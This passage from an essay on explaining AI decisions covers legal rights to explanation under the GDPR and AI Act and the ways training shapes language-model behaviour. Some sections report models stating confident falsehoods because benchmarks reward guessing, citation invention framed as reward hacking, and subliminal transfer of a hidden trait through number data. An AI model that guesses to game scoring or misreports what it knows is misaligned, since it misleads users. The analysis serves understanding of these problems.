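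- Sensitivity-based explanations state what change to the input would have changed the output: "The network would not have flagged your X-ray without the shadow in the lower left lung."
- Case-based explanations point to similar examples in the training data: "Of the ten training X-rays most similar to yours, eight had the label 'disease'."
- Demographic explanations describe the people who received a similar result: "Of the 180 patients whose X-rays the network flagged in the test, 120 were over 65."
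- Performance-based explanations state how reliable the output is for people like the patient: "The network wrongly flagged 12 of the 60 healthy patients over 80, or 20%, compared with 10% of healthy patients of all ages."

Of these four sentences, only the one about the shadow explains why the network flagged the X-ray. The sentence about patients over 65 describes a pattern among the outputs. The network computes its score from the image alone, so the patient's name and recorded age play no part in it, although signs of age in the image might. The figures for patients over 80 help her decide how far to trust the flag, and in Ursin and colleagues' scheme they would belong with the risks of this particular system, one level below the reason for an output. The two classifications therefore do not match exactly, since information can be about one patient's case without explaining the output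 she received.

Whether similar cases explain an output depends on the type of model. Ursin and colleagues describe K-nearest neighbour, a simple model that stores every training image with its label. To classify a new image, it finds the K stored images closest to it and assigns the most common label among them. If K is ten and eight of the ten are labelled "disease", those eight images are the reason for the result. Such models are less accurate than deep neural networks. The X-ray classifier does not look up any training images when it scores a new one. To find similar cases for it, someone has to choose a similarity measure and search the training data afterwards, and the cases they find may have little to do with how the network reached its score.

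### Why general information is seldom enough for the person affected

Edwards and Veale consider subject-centric explanations more promising for people who seek an individual remedy. A patient who wants to contest her result needs to find something wrong with it, but the five model-centric statements would be the same if the network had not flagged her X-ray. The test figures show that half of the 180 flags were wrong, but she cannot tell from them whether her own flag is wrong.

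Edwards and Veale also point out that explanations get worse as the number of factors in a decision grows. A summary of the whole X-ray classifier has to cover every image it might receive. A faint shadow might raise the score in one image and make no difference in another, and an average over both would describe neither. If a short summary did reproduce every output, the developer could use it in place of the network. A subject-centric explanation is easier to give because it only has to cover the model's behaviour close to one case. Edwards and Veale see particular promise in letting people explore that behaviour themselves by changing an input and seeing what happens to the output.

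Explanations of this kind can also protect trade secrets. Edwards and Veale distinguish between explaining a model by taking it apart and explaining it from outside, by building a simpler model of how it behaves. A developer can provide the second kind of explanation without handing over the weights. Similarly, a hospital could find out whether the shadow mattered by removing it from the image and running the classifier again.

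But subject-centric explanations can fail to reveal harm to groups. Edwards and Veale stress that harm from algorithms often falls on groups, while data protection law gives rights to individuals. They cite a 2013 study in which the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney checked the adverts that Google delivered with searches for 2,184 names associated with a racial group. On one of two websites, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert that suggested an arrest record. An explanation of one advert to one person would not have revealed this pattern. Similarly, if the X-ray classifier misses the disease more often in women, no woman can discover this from an account of her own X-ray. Someone has to compare the classifier's error rates across many women and men, and the result is model-centric.

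Partly for this reason, Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was the best remedy. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations that do not help them get a wrong corrected. They preferred that regulators and civil society groups have the power to examine whole systems for accuracy and bias.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Edwards and Veale wrote shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15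 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision. The phrase appears only in recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles. Recitals help judges interpret EU laws but do not normally create obligations.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR does not guarantee an explanation of individual decisions. Edwards and Veale summarize their argument. First, earlier drafts of the law indicate that legislators deliberately left such a guarantee out of Article 22. Second, Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains a person's data, before there is any decision to explain, so they can cover only how the system works in general. Third, a person can use Article 15 after a decision, but it refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing,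 which also seems to mean consequences that have not yet happened. On this reading, a lender would have to tell applicants that it uses an automated system and roughly how that system works, but would not have to give a rejected applicant the reason for her rejection.

Edwards and Veale agreed in part. They found the case for a right to an explanation under Article 22 "shaky", although they noted that recital 71 says people "should" have one. A person who consents to an automated decision loses the right to stop it, and they thought it would be odd if she gained an equally powerful right in exchange. In some cases she would also have to know which inputs the system used before she could show that she was entitled to an explanation, and finding that out would already take something like an explanation.

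Edwards and Veale were more hopeful about Article 15. Since people ask for access after a company has processed their data, the company can tell them about a decision it has already made. Recital 63, which comments on this right, mentions the consequences of processing without the word "envisaged", and Edwards and Veale suggested that a purely forward-looking reading would defeat the law's purpose. But they doubted that anyone could meaningfully explain a complex model. They also noted that people had hardly used a similar right in EU law since 1995, probably because companies could refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.

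The legal scholar Margot Kaminski considered explanation in terms of the other rights it serves. In a 2019 article, quoted in BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), she wrote, "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." By the same reasoning, a person with a right to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it.

### The EU court's judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

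The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). In Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. When the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, it replied that it did not have to say more because of a trade secret.

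An Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in 2019. CK then had to ask another court, in Vienna, to enforce the ruling, and that court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should hand over scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this EU law required.

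The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. It reasoned, much as Kaminski does, that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The right therefore covers more than the general information that Wachter and her colleagues describe.

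The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in easily intelligible terms, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complex.

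For credit scoring of this kind, the court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. Edwards and Veale call this a sensitivity-based explanation. If the agency told her that she would have passed had she lived at her address for three years instead of one, she could check whether it had the right date, and argue that a recent move says little about whether she will pay 10 euros a month. An expert might learn more from the formula, but CK would have to work out for herself which part had counted against her.

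The formula and CK's data together come close to a full explanation of her score by Hempel's standard, but the court requires an explanation she can understand and use. By the same reasoning, handing over a neural network's weights or a record of every multiplication would not be enough.

A shorter account still has to describe what the company actually did, so the choice of method matters. If the company changes one input and reruns the same model, the result shows how that model behaves. If it trains a simpler stand-in model and explains that instead, the stand-in may have reached the same answer in a different way. An explanation based on a single changed input can also leave out a lot. CK might learn that a longer stay at her address would have been enough, without learning that her age had also lowered her score. The company's duty to make clear which data it used would fill part of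 this gap.

The court also dealt with the contradiction between the good score and the refusal. If the agency had calculated another profile of CK for the phone operator, she has a right to see it, and the agency must explain how it arrived at that profile. Her right to check that her personal data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15.

The court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be balanced case by case.

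The judgment covers decisions under Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing. The court had ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. If a radiologist examines every X-ray and uses the classifier's flag only as a second opinion, the patient probably has no right to an explanation under this judgment.

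### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products and their uses, contains another right to an explanation that does not require the decision to be fully automated. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system, rather than its developer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

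These high-risk systems are the ones listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the annex includes AI systems for employers, schools, police, courts and migration authorities, and systems that affect who can get essential services.

Article 86 seems to apply formally already, but it is unlikely to have much practical effect before December 2027. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. However, Article 86 depends on Annex III systems being classified as high-risk, and the AI Omnibus, an amending law the EU published in July 2026, postponed the rules for that classification until 2 December 2027.

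Even then, it may not apply to older systems. Under the amending law, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A bank that keeps using an unchanged credit-scoring program from 2026 might therefore owe its customers no explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe them one under the GDPR.

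Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that this may limit Article 86's practical effect, because the GDPR already provides a similar right. The main gap Article 86 could fill is where a human makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system.

Two national courts have nevertheless asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. In case C-806/24, a court in Sofia asked whether a mobile phone customer may learn how the company automatically generated her invoices, and from what elements and parameters (EUR-Lex, *YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). One question in case C-245/25 is whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by checking an AI system's result against professional skill and experience (EU Law Radar). Smith wrote in May 2026 that neither case could yet succeed under Article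 86 (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*).

The question about the expert shows how easily one kind of answer can replace another. An expert who checks a result can tell the person that it is probably right. This may be what the person most needs to know, but it does not explain what role the system played or what the decision depended on.

The consumer organisation BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines on Article 86. It argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also applies to that article, since both laws refer to "meaningful" information and both aim to let people exercise other rights. Under the AI Act, these include the right to complain to a supervisory authority about breaches of the Act. BEUC therefore wants explanations to reveal, for example, whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation. An explanation based on a changed address might help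 CK contest her score, but it would not provide this model-centric information.

Article 86 would probably not help the X-ray patient, because it covers only Annex III of the AI Act. A European Commission presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026) places the law on medical devices under Annex I. Her claim to information would then rest mainly on medical law. Ursin and colleagues explain that the German Civil Code requires doctors to tell patients in understandable terms about a procedure's nature, risks, prospects and alternatives.

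### Whether the levels form one scale

Ursin and colleagues call their levels "consecutive steps of escalation" and draw them as an iceberg. The doctor and patient start at the top and descend as far as the patient wants. This suggests that a patient who reaches the bottom has passed through every level above it. But they also write that patients may want any combination of levels. A patient who knows a lot about medicine but little about technology may ask for the reasons behind a result and decline to hear how the system works.

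Suppose the classifier does not flag a patient's X-ray at the third hospital, and she asks why. Her doctor runs a test and finds that the network would have flagged the image if it had contained a shadow above a certain size in the lower left lung. The doctor tells her this, which is true and sounds reassuring. She now has an answer at the fourth level, because she knows why the network passed her X-ray rather than flagging it.

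Yet nobody has told her where the training images came from or how the network performs at this hospital, so she does not know that it misses 40 of every 100 patients with the disease there, compared with 10 in the developer's test. That information belongs to the third level, and she needs it to judge how much the result should reassure her. An engineer, by contrast, could know the training data, the architecture and every test result and still be unable to say why the network passed this X-ray.

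To understand the doctor's answer, the patient has to know that the network reads an image and decides whether to flag it. This is a small part of the third level, and she can know it without knowing anything about error rates or training data. Only the first level has to come before the others, since a doctor cannot explain an AI system's output without disclosing that one was used.

In a simple model, a complete explanation of the system also explains each output. Someone who has all the images stored in a K-nearest-neighbour model, and knows how it measures similarity, can work out why it gave any result. People know far too little about a large neural network as a whole to explain its outputs this way. Even in the simple model, though, a patient who has seen the ten images closest to her own has learned almost nothing about how the model handles other patients' images.

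Ursin and colleagues' survey of technical methods also fits the view that these are separate questions. They list counterfactuals, which show what change would alter an output, and feature attribution, which includes heat maps, as explaining only why a system gave a particular output. They say prototypes, which are representative training images, help explain both the system and its individual outputs. Their classification is not always consistent. They list feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate part of a network, as serving all three levels above disclosure, but say in the text that it does not explain why a network classified a specific image as cancer.

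If the levels are separate questions, a doctor needs more than the rule that higher stakes call for more levels. The rule indicates roughly how much to explain, but the doctor should choose which questions to answer based on what the patient has to decide. A patient considering surgery after a flag may be helped more by hearing that half of the flags in the developer's test were wrong than by seeing a heat map of her own lungs, even though the error rate is one level lower on the scale.

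## Explaining behaviour from architecture, training objective and training data

A developer who cannot say why the X-ray classifier flagged a particular image still knows its architecture, training objective and training data. These facts can explain some of a model's behaviour without anyone looking inside it. Most research on this concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models extend a text piece by piece. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust the models to follow instructions and give useful answers.

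### Tokens and context windows

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a language model a number for each one, so the model does not receive the letters themselves. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which is split into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the name contains, and each time it answered 2 or 3. Two other chatbots did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

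Tokens alone do not seem to explain the mistake. The number that stands for EEP does not show which letters are in it, but a model can learn how its tokens are spelled. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked two OpenAI models to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, also works with tokens, yet it spelled out the name and counted one D.

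Tokenization explains why a model needs the extra step of recalling a word's spelling to count its letters. It does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 was wrong where DeepSeek-R1 was right, since both models faced the same obstacle. Nor does it explain why the wrong answer was 2 or 3 rather than 5.

Architecture explains more when it makes something impossible. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". In both cases the model has only the words "out of" to go on, so it must treat the two sentences alike. If it chooses "her mind" with probability q, it is wrong about the woman with probability 1 − q and wrong about the man with probability q. The average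 error rate is therefore

½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever q is, and no amount of training data can lower it.

Current models can take in far more text, but their context window, the amount they can process at once, is still limited. If a conversation outgrows the window and the software drops the beginning, the chatbot cannot use a name that the user mentioned only there. If the name is inside the window and the chatbot fails to use it, the failure needs another explanation. Similarly, if the X-ray classifier shrinks every image before analysing it, a shadow so small that the shrinking removes it cannot affect the score.

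### What next-word training predicts

McCoy and colleagues proposed explaining language models' behaviour by the problem the models were trained to solve. They call this the teleological approach and borrow it from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, for example, has to find the thousands of seeds it stores each year, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies less on stored seeds. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

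They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so it should make no difference whether that sentence is common or strange. To see why it might, consider Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how probable the answer is as text. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give every wrong answer a first factor of zero, but one that has learned it imperfectly gives several candidates a nonzero first factor. Suppose the correct answer ends in "a bridge of their owl" and fits the code three times as well as "a bridge of their own", but the version with "own" is 1,000 times as probable as text. The product is then about 333 times as large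 for the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the word order to make the sentences even less probable. When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The approach also predicted which mistakes the models would make. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but odd one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary word more often than they correctly gave the odd one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility".

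GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It decoded 82% of sentences encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder, but people rarely use it, whereas a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Sorting followed the same pattern. Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82% and 80% of number lists correctly, respectively.

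One result did not fit. Forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, which makes it by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily test an explanation that depends on data they do not have.

These figures describe models from 2023. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had also trained to solve problems in steps. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On the original tests, it did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", it again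 sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more reasoning tokens for the rare second-letter version.

Adding a new objective thus improved the model where one would expect, though some signs of the old one remained. The percentages are a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger. But McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others. A model that gets every answer right does not refute that claim, although its accuracy can no longer be used to test it.

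### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Kalai and colleagues use the training objective to explain hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their argument covers both pretraining and the tests that developers use afterwards.

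For the first part, they assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

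err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of errors in the text the model generates, err_quiz is its error rate on the quiz, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the probability they really have.

The proof deals with the two quiz mistakes separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the quiz. If the model rejects true statements, their probabilities are below the 1/|E| threshold. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about the right total probability, but the true ones can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

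A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If a model gets 30% of the quiz wrong and δ is 0.02, at least 57% of its statements about birthdays will be false. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

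Language models have particular difficulty with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from other words but cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that for such facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, the next bird is quite likely to be a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all.

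The second part of the argument is that post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance but often does not, because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If tests deducted 3 points for each error, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than "I don't know" only if p is above 0.75.

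In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects whether a simple remedy for hallucinations looks worthwhile. A model answers each question twice and withholds its answer if the two answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the remedy lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was subtracted for each error. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy.

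The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how many of any model's errors it has caused. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model may invent a reference because it cannot retrieve the right one, or because training rewarded it for answering anyway. Kalai and colleagues name both factors, but their analysis does not separate them. The 2026 study tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

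Invented references are also awkward for the theory. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear in the training data several times, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result sets only a minimum error rate, and that networks may represent references poorly. This reply is consistent with the theorem, but if it is right, the number of facts that appear only once does not explain these errors. "Poor representation" is also close to the filler terms that Craver warns about, unless someone can say what makes the representation poor.

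### What the training data explain

A model's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes that pretraining passes on the errors, biases and outdated information in the data up to that date. A model that cannot search the web can therefore only guess who won an election held after its cutoff. The cutoff explains why the model does not know the winner, but not why it names a candidate instead of saying that it doesn't know, which depends on post-training.

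The effect of leaving a group out of the training data is harder to predict. If none of the 200,000 X-rays used to train the classifier had come from children, the developer would have good reason to expect more mistakes on children's X-rays. But the developer could not tell from this gap whether the network would miss the disease in children or flag too many healthy ones. It might even do well, if the signs of the disease look the same at every age. Someone would have to test it on children's X-rays to find out.

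The best way to show that the data cause a tendency is to change the data and train again. Such experiments matter for the theory of hallucination, which Vempala, one of its authors, described as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often the statements were repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Citing this work, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate a model's hallucination rate if the model is well calibrated.

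Miao and Kearns also trained small neural networks on invented biographies. In one experiment with a T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, although the share of facts that appeared once had not changed. With two GPT-2 models, which have a different architecture, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, and repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. The effect of the data therefore depended on the architecture, much as the effect of one fertiliser in Northcott's example depended on the other. The models were small and the facts were simple, so the percentages may not carry over to a large chatbot.

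### When models built the same way behave differently

Two models built the same way can behave differently, so facts about how a model was built do not fully explain its behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines such cases. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use.

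For example, suppose the developer trains the X-ray classifier again with the images in a different order. Both networks flag 90 of the 100 test X-rays that show the disease, but at the third hospital the new network flags 75% of such X-rays, while the original flags 60%. This could happen if the original relied partly on a fine texture that accompanies the disease in images from the first two hospitals, while the new network relied more on the shape of the shadow. The networks would then perform equally well on the test images, where texture and shape always appear together, but differ at the third hospital, where different scanners blur the texture.

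The developer's description of the data and architecture would be the same for both networks, so it could not explain why one does better than the other at the third hospital. It could still explain why both do worse there than in the test. The 50 networks that Zech and colleagues retrained show the same problem for individual patients, even within one collection of images.

Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that some networks do this by adding angles, a method that became known as the Clock algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary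 Transformers* (2024), the network turns the two numbers into rotations, combines them with a trigonometric identity, and scores each possible answer by rotating back by that answer's angle.

Zhong and colleagues found that other networks learn a method they call the Pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, while the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have their midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can find the sum from the line on which the midpoint lies. The method fails for 10 and 4 because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel.

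Someone who knew only the task and the training data could not tell which algorithm a network had learned. The architecture also matters, since networks switch abruptly between two algorithms as researchers vary the networks' width and the strength of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. Once researchers have mapped these switches, they can predict the algorithm from the architecture, but they have to look inside the networks to make the map.

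*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Clock and Pizza networks, though they differ in detail, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4 is 2 itself. In the networks, each group of units favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and the groups together pick out one. The task may therefore determine the general method but not the details.

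Training data can also affect a model in ways that a description of the data would not reveal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which did not mention cats. The second model sometimes acquired the obsession and named the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

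"Sequences of three-digit numbers" would accurately describe such data, but nobody reading that description would expect the trained model to love cats. Readers would have had a hint if it had also included the name of the model that generated the numbers and the instructions that model was given. Even full access to the numbers would not have shown an ordinary reader how they would affect the trained model. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, the training method is also part of the explanation. OpenAI does not publish details of how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders cannot easily check this for the GPT models.

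### Whether training pressure is a cause

Training is part of the causal history of every output, and so are test scores if developers use them to decide which models to release. On Lewis's account, both therefore help explain whatever a model does, but only in a weak sense.

Hitchcock and Woodward also require the explanation to predict correctly how the behaviour would change if someone changed the training. Miao and Kearns's experiments meet this standard directly, at least for small models. The evidence from McCoy and colleagues is less direct. By varying the sentences and tasks, they showed that GPT-4's accuracy depended on probability, but they did not train a second GPT-4 on different text. The comparison with o1 involves different training, but the models may also differ in other ways.

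McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that teleological explanations in biology can mislead. The same danger exists here, since almost any quirk of a language model can be traced to next-word prediction after the fact. Their own explanation is more convincing because it also predicted where there should be little difference, such as between sorting numbers in ascending and descending order.

According to the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, any well-calibrated language model that does badly on the quiz must also generate errors, however its developers trained it. This is not a causal claim. It explains the errors in the way that arithmetic explains why three people cannot share 23 coins equally, whatever method they try. The causal part of the explanation is that pretraining makes models well calibrated, so hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer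 a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

Explanations of this type work best for a model's tendencies, its typical mistakes and what it cannot do. They explain a single output only in special cases. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so its architecture explains why it ignored a "she" that came earlier in a given sentence. Next-word training explains fairly well why GPT-4 wrote "big responsibility" rather than "beige responsibility". But GPT-4 also decoded "our Copyright Users" as "our Prophetic Users", which is hardly more probable. Its training helps to explain why it was likely to make a mistake with such an unusual sentence, but not why it produced "Prophetic".

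The X-ray classifier has a lower detection rate at the third hospital because it learned from images taken on other scanners. This explanation does not settle whether the scanner caused it to miss a particular patient's disease there.

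## What validation and performance figures tell a user

A radiologist who cannot find out why an X-ray classifier flagged a patient can still find out how often it is wrong. Developers measure this by validation, which means testing the finished model on data they did not use to train it. The test produces simple counts, but the percentages calculated from them are easy to misread.

### How likely a flagged patient is to be ill

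The developer's test of the classifier gave these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disease | 90 | 810 | 900 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the network flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. A patient who has just been flagged does not know whether she is ill, so she needs a different figure, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Statisticians call this the *positive predictive value*, and computer scientists call it *precision*. In the test it was 90 of 180, or 50%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, was 810 of 820, or about 99%.

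Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. In the developer's test, one patient in ten had it. Suppose a clinic uses the classifier to screen 10,000 people, of whom only 100 are ill, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The network flags 90 of the ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 90 of 1,080 flagged people, or about 8%, have the disease. If p is the share of people tested who are ill, the general formula is

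positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, a probability of 50%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. A flag is equally strong evidence in both places, but people at the clinic were much less likely to be ill to begin with.

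Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. The network classified 900 of the 1,000 test X-rays correctly, an accuracy of 90%. A program that never flagged anyone would also have been 90% accurate in the test, and 99% accurate at the screening clinic.

A developer can also trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. With a higher threshold, the network might flag 70 of the 100 ill patients and only 18 of the 900 healthy ones. About four in five flags would then be correct, but the network would miss 30 ill patients instead of 10. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital cannot work out from the AUROC alone how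 many false alarms to expect.

### How much a small test can show

If the developer had tested the network on 100 other ill patients from the same hospitals, it might have flagged 87 or 93 of them. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result. One common method, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, keeps every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

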